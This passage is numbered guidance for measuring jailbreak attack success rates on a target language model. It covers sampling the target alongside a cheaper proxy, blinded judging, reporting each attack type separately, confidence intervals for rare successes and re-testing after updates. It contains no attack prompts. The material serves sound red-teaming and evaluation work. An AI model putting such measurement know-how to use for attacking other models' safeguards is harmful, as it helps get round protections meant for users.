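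2. Run the proxy on a large number of these prompts and the target on a random sample, and fix the sample's size before seeing any results. At an ASR of 12%, a margin of ±3 points takes about 450 target queries, or about 370 with the weighted correction and the example's proxy. Many different requests are better than many versions of a few. If 200 prompts consist of ten versions each of 20 requests, and results for the same request have a correlation of 0.2, they are worth only about 71 independent prompts.

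3. Judge both models' responses in the same way, without telling human raters which model wrote them. Errors on the target matter most, because the correction treats the target's judged results as the truth. The tester should therefore adjust the final estimate for the judge's error rates on the target.

4. Report each type of attack separately, with its own correction. An overall ASR of 16% might come from equal numbers of prompts of two types, one with an ASR of 30% and the other with 2%. Someone who used only the first type would succeed nearly twice as often as the overall figure suggests. Separate results need more queries, since 200 spread over five types leave only 40 for each, and at an ASR of 12% the standard error is then about five points.

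5. Publish an interval with every estimate, along with the number of prompts that worked on both models, on each model alone and on neither. The usual formula breaks down when successes are rare. If none of 200 prompts works on the target, it gives a standard error of zero, while an exact 95% interval runs from 0% to 1.8%.

6. Repeat the target sample after every known update, and at regular intervals in case the provider makes changes without announcing them. An old correction can't be reused. If an update halves the target's ASR to 6%, subtracting the old 18 points from the proxy's 30% still gives 12%. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size, the tester needs about 350 new prompts before the update and 350 after it.
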